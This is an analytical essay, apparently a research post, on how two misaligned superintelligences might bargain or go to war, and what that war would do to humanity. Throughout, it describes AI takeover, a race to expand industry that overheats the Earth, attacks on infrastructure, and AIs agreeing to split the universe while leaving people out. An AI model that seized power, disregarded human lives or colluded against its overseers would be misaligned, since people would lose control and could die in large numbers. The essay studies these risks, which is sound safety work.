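*A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides a conflict into two phases, before and after a time T, when both AIs first know exactly which program the other has bound itself to. The programs then bargain. If they have locked in incompatible demands, each AI does what its program specifies, which may be to fight. Before T, an AI can bind itself to limits on its future program, open or close channels through which it learns about its rival's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. The AIs need not bind themselves at the same moment or have accurate beliefs about each other. The model assumes that neither has private information and that all commitments are fully credible.

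In this model, the remedies work only if neither AI has already made a commitment that rules them out. An AI that commits to a program of 70% or war leaves no room for a fallback. If it instead demands 70% but accepts a draw when the demands clash, it can avoid war with a rival that does the same. An AI that cannot yet write such a program could make a partial commitment by binding itself to include a fallback and choosing its demand later.

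The danger is therefore greatest if AIs learn to make rigid demands before they learn to make conditional ones. A leader might be able to make only rigid demands in its first weeks, because it is probably easier to build a successor that insists on 91% than to prove what that successor would have demanded in other circumstances. An AI that needed more time could close its communication channels, so its rival would gain nothing by announcing a rigid demand early. But if both did this, each might commit to a demand without knowing the other's.

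DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if an AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. A successor that already has the new goal would lose something if its rival carried out a threat against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If the AI sets its demands first and adds the goal afterwards, it may demand too much because it doesn't yet care about the new goal.

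DiGiovanni thinks AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, since these can reduce the damage from conflict without weakening either side. But he does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, because AIs that are good at many other things may still not reason carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. He has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements. Developers could also rule out a remedy by accident. An AI trained never to change its values without human approval could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed every human.

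A draw or fallback round fails if even one AI cannot or will not take part, and an unforgiving AI might refuse. Suppose each AI in the 50% or 70% example independently has a 90% chance of being ready in time to replace war with a draw, and their demands stay the same. Both are ready 81% of the time, so the chance of war falls from 44% to about 8%.

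## What a war between superintelligences would do to humanity and the biosphere

Draws, fallback rounds and surrogate goals are all ways for the two AIs to avoid the losses they would suffer in a war. People could lose far more in that war than either AI would, and nothing in the bargaining model makes the AIs take people's losses into account.

### Losses that neither AI counts

An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction, such as the neighbours of a smoky factory. The deaths of 8 billion people could be an externality of a war between two misaligned AIs. If neither AI cares about those deaths, they don't widen the bargaining range, and the AIs are as likely to fight as they would be if no one lived on Earth.

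An indifferent AI would still have a reason to keep people alive while it needed their work. In the first weeks, people would run most of the power stations, mines and chip factories, and an AI that lost its workers could lose the war. But this protection would last only until robots could replace them, and each AI would be trying to build those robots as quickly as possible.

Even an AI that cared about people might attack. Suppose a patient AI expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.1, and war would destroy 1% of the prize. Under Powell's condition, it attacks now. If it also minded the human deaths and its rival didn't, it would have to mind them as much as losing 9% of the prize, or about 1.8 billion galaxies, to hold back. A concern a billion times weaker could not prevent the war, but it might still lead the AI to spare the survivors if it won.

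### What the fighting itself could destroy

The AIs would probably attack each other's electricity supply and computing, because each needs these to keep fighting. Hospitals, water pumps and food distribution depend on the same power stations, and some data centres may be inside cities. In a post about how many people an AI takeover would kill, John Clark Levin (2026) argues that a society can compensate for damage only up to a point. For example, deaths can rise more than tenfold when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals. A war that cut off electricity for a few days might therefore kill few people, while one that cut it off for months could kill a large part of the population. The length of the outage might make little difference to AIs with their own generators.

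Nuclear weapons could do much more damage. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), by RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, describes a small team's study of whether an AI could exterminate humanity. The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter caused by smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight. Attacks on the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

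An engineered disease would be useless against a machine, but an AI might use one against people who were working or fighting for its rival, or to stop people from building a third superintelligence. Vermeer's team considered disease a plausible cause of human extinction, although the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They also considered extinction plausible from the release of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide.

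### Heat from a race to build industry

Construction is a slower danger. Factories and power stations help an AI win a war, so each AI would have a reason to expand its industry as fast as it could. According to *The industrial explosion*, a fully automated economy could copy itself about once a year using present physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a similar rate from US government tables of what every industry buys from every other. Physical output now takes decades to double.

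Nearly all the energy that an economy uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate what this would do to a planet like the Earth if energy use kept growing. In 2022 people used about 180,000 terawatt-hours, which averages 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, this is 340 watts, and the Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the other 238. Dividing 238 by 0.04 gives about 5,900, and

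log₂ 5,900 ≈ 12.5

so human power use would equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs after twelve or thirteen doublings.

To get rid of the extra heat, the Earth would have to become warmer. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and the Earth's average is now about 288 kelvins, or 15 °C. If waste heat adds Q watts per square metre, the warming in degrees is

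288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

| Doublings of 2022 energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | Negligible beside the greenhouse effect |
| 9 | 21 | 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide |
| 10 | 41 | 12 °C | Heat makes large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals |
| 12 | 165 | 41 °C | The Earth may begin to lose its water to space |
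| 12.5 | 238 | 54 °C | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |

Nine doublings would take more than 300 years at the industrial era's average growth rate of about 2% a year, but only nine years at one doubling a year. The real dates would be somewhat later, because the oceans take years to warm and because the AIs might start with only a small part of the world's industry, though each halving of the starting point adds only a year. But Balbi and Lingam expect their formula to underestimate the warming, since it ignores other changes in the climate that growth might cause.

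Solar power produces less extra heat, because panels mostly capture sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. If panels covered the whole planet and reflected nothing, they would add 102 watts of heat per square metre, enough for about 27 °C of warming, and would block sunlight from reaching any plants.

The AIs could avoid overheating the Earth by moving their industry into space. But if building there was slower at first, an AI that moved might fall behind a rival that kept building on the ground. Heat would also be a much smaller problem for the AIs than for people because, as Levin points out, electronics can survive in a much wider range of climates.

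### Mass death, extinction and ruin of the biosphere

Of the possible catastrophes, mass death would take the least to cause. A long failure of electricity and trade, or a nuclear war, could cause it without either AI intending it.

Extinction is much harder to bring about, because a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it wanted to, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and could keep going without human support.

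Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plan. The winner of a war between superintelligences would also have little need to persuade people or hide from them, and could probably manage without their labour. The remaining requirement for extinction is that the winner wants it. Vermeer adds that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but these covered nuclear war, disease and climate change caused by greenhouse gases. Waste heat could cause extinction by accident. An AI that went through 12 doublings to keep up with its rival would kill nearly everyone outside a cooled shelter.

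The biosphere could collapse while people survived, or the reverse. Nine doublings might destroy most ecosystems and still leave people alive in cooled buildings, eating industrially produced food. A disease that affected only humans would leave the forests standing. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI with a very slight preference for keeping people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter.

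### How many people might die

Greenblatt estimates the deaths that would follow if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. On average, about half of all people would die, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He describes the notes as "pretty low-effort" and the topic as very speculative. He divides the deaths by cause:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
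| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction; about 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or do something equivalent | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die. With a 25% chance of extinction, the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half.

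The estimate for industrial expansion depends mainly on whether the AIs care about people at all. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 15% to 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together, these estimates imply about a 70% chance that a small motive would exist and be enough. An industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate could make such a motive more likely to fail. If the race raised the chance of failure to 60%, the chance that a small motive would exist and be enough would fall to about a third. One commenter on the notes puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%.

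Levin replies with a much higher estimate, that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He thinks outcomes between very few deaths and extinction are unlikely, because people would fight back and either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the downsides rationally, because current models that defy people have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious character.

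The two estimates may differ partly because they define a takeover differently. Overall, Levin forecasts a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. His figure of 89% fits these numbers if a takeover always kills more than 1% of people and the intermediate cases kill half on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is 0.89. Greenblatt's definition also includes takeovers that kill almost nobody.

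Neither estimate is specifically about a war between two AIs. Levin's argument that people would provoke their own extermination is weaker for such a war, because the AIs would be fighting each other. They might kill a third of humanity as a side effect and have no particular reason to kill the rest.

### The price of sparing people

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. He estimates that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. For humanity, a trillionth would be about $100 a year, and Christiano says most societies would pay far more than that to preserve the environment or avoid killing strangers.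 An AI with complicated preferences might easily care that much about the people who created it.

Ord's figures support this arithmetic, since a month's delay would put only about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe out of reach. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose very little energy. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth.

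Soares doubts that a misaligned AI would care even this much. He thinks making a superintelligence care slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An indifferent AI would use whatever was worth the effort of collecting, including plants. He recalls that burning the plants on a patch of ground yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there, though he hasn't checked the figure for years.

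A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that slightly preferring something doesn't lead an agent to give up a little for it. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches, and an AI that slightly liked having people around might still choose one more galaxy over them every time. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI that would actually give up the small amount of resources needed to keep people alive. He thinks even people who judge actions mostly by their consequences would probably not kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy.

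An AI that pauses its growth to keep the Earth habitable loses far more if it has a rival. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every year, and each one's chance of winning a war is proportional to its industry. An AI that pauses for a month falls about 6% behind, and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 48.6%. That loss is almost 900 million times what it would lose from the same pause without a rival. An AI willing to give up a billionth of the prize for people could pause for five years without a rival, but for only a fifth of a second in this race. Even a leader with a 99.9% chance of winning would lose more than 3 million times as much from a month's pause as it would without a rival.

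Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Being a few days ahead could give one AI a much larger share of the resources, even though a few days' delay hardly changes the total the AIs get. Soares accepts that speed matters in a fight but doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

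If both AIs paused together, neither would fall behind, and the loss from pausing would return to its original level. Together they would lose less than half a galaxy from a month's delay. An AI that cared about people could compensate an indifferent rival for its half of that loss if it joined the pause. They would still have to verify the pause, as with any other limit on growth, and an impatient AI would demand more compensation.

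### What could keep the war narrow

Earth's industry is negligible compared with the galaxies, but it is the only industry the AIs have at the start. Each would gain more by capturing its rival's factories and power stations in working order than by destroying them. Even an AI that didn't care about people would therefore have some reason to avoid burning cities.

The war might be very short. If one AI took over the other's machines through their software, people might notice little more than a few interrupted services. But an AI that feared such an attack could have hidden copies of itself in computers around the world, and its rival might have to disable those computers to be sure of winning. Hidden copies make a first strike less tempting, but they could also spread the fighting to equipment that people need to stay alive.

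Killing people may also be poor strategy. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might want to keep human allies while it gains power, and notes that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. A commenter replies that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, which an AI wouldn't need. Greenblatt accepts that mass death becomes more likely with many rogue AIs in different situations, because at least one of them might benefit from it.

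People could also threaten both AIs by building another superintelligence, which Soares sees as a reason for an AI to eliminate them. One commenter on his post replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using much less than a trillionth of its resources. In a war, though, those guards might be more useful fighting the other AI.

Opponents sometimes leave certain targets or weapons alone without ever making a formal agreement. Goldstein describes this as a choice between limited and total war. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If q is the probability that the rival will show restraint, limiting the war is better when

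0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q)

which means that q must be above one half. Shared conventions help each side expect restraint from the other.

Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would find such conventions on their own. As a substitute, he mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing price lists for acts of war, which could match each human city with a cluster of an AI's computers. Two AIs could more easily agree to spare each other's data centres, but that rule would mainly help people living near those data centres.

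If one AI valued people, its rival might threaten a city to win concessions, just as it might threaten a factory. The AI that valued people would want a rule protecting them, but it might have to give up something else to get it.

Experiments with current models suggest that they recognise at least one traditional limit. All three models in Payne's simulations treated the first use of nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional attack, but they still used nuclear weapons. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes, and after 18% of those that crossed the threshold into tactical nuclear use.

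Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found more restraint when models advised a state on a single decision. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and varied which country the models advised. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and most of these recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to advise against any escalation.

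A convention works best if each side can predict the other, but the models were not very consistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons most often when advising North Korea. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, and a superintelligence might be much more consistent. It might also see no reason to keep a human convention that its rival did not need.

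### Whether peace between the AIs would protect people

A settlement would spare people the fighting, but it might not protect them for long. In their draft on the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people are safer with several superintelligences than with one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being aligned. A sole survivor would then have only that 10% chance, but if a large number survived, about 10% of them would be aligned and could defend human interests. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that this advantage could disappear if the AIs kept fighting, because humanity might become a "civilian casualty".

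If two AIs had independent chances of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned would be 19%. But if both are misaligned, neither has a reason to negotiate on people's behalf. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that several AIs could agree to split the universe without including humanity in the talks. Another expects AIs to cooperate to take power from people while competing with each other, as colonial powers did. War might give people some bargaining power for a time, since each AI could need workers or allies until there was a settlement.

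The AIs might agree to limit growth in order to avoid a preventive war, and this could protect the climate even if neither cared about it. A deal about distant galaxies would not by itself limit industry on Earth. If a growth agreement held that industry to 100 times present human energy use, waste heat would cause only about 1.2 °C of warming. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about automated industry, explains why competition makes such restraint unstable, so the AIs would have to be able to enforce the limit.

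In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs leave the Earth to people, but one of the three AIs negotiating is loyal to its makers. Two misaligned AIs might reach a similar deal if at least one of them cared slightly about people, because peace would let them spare the Earth at little sacrifice. They could then build a successor together to protect the Earth permanently. If neither cared about people, that successor could instead permanently enforce a division that left people with nothing.
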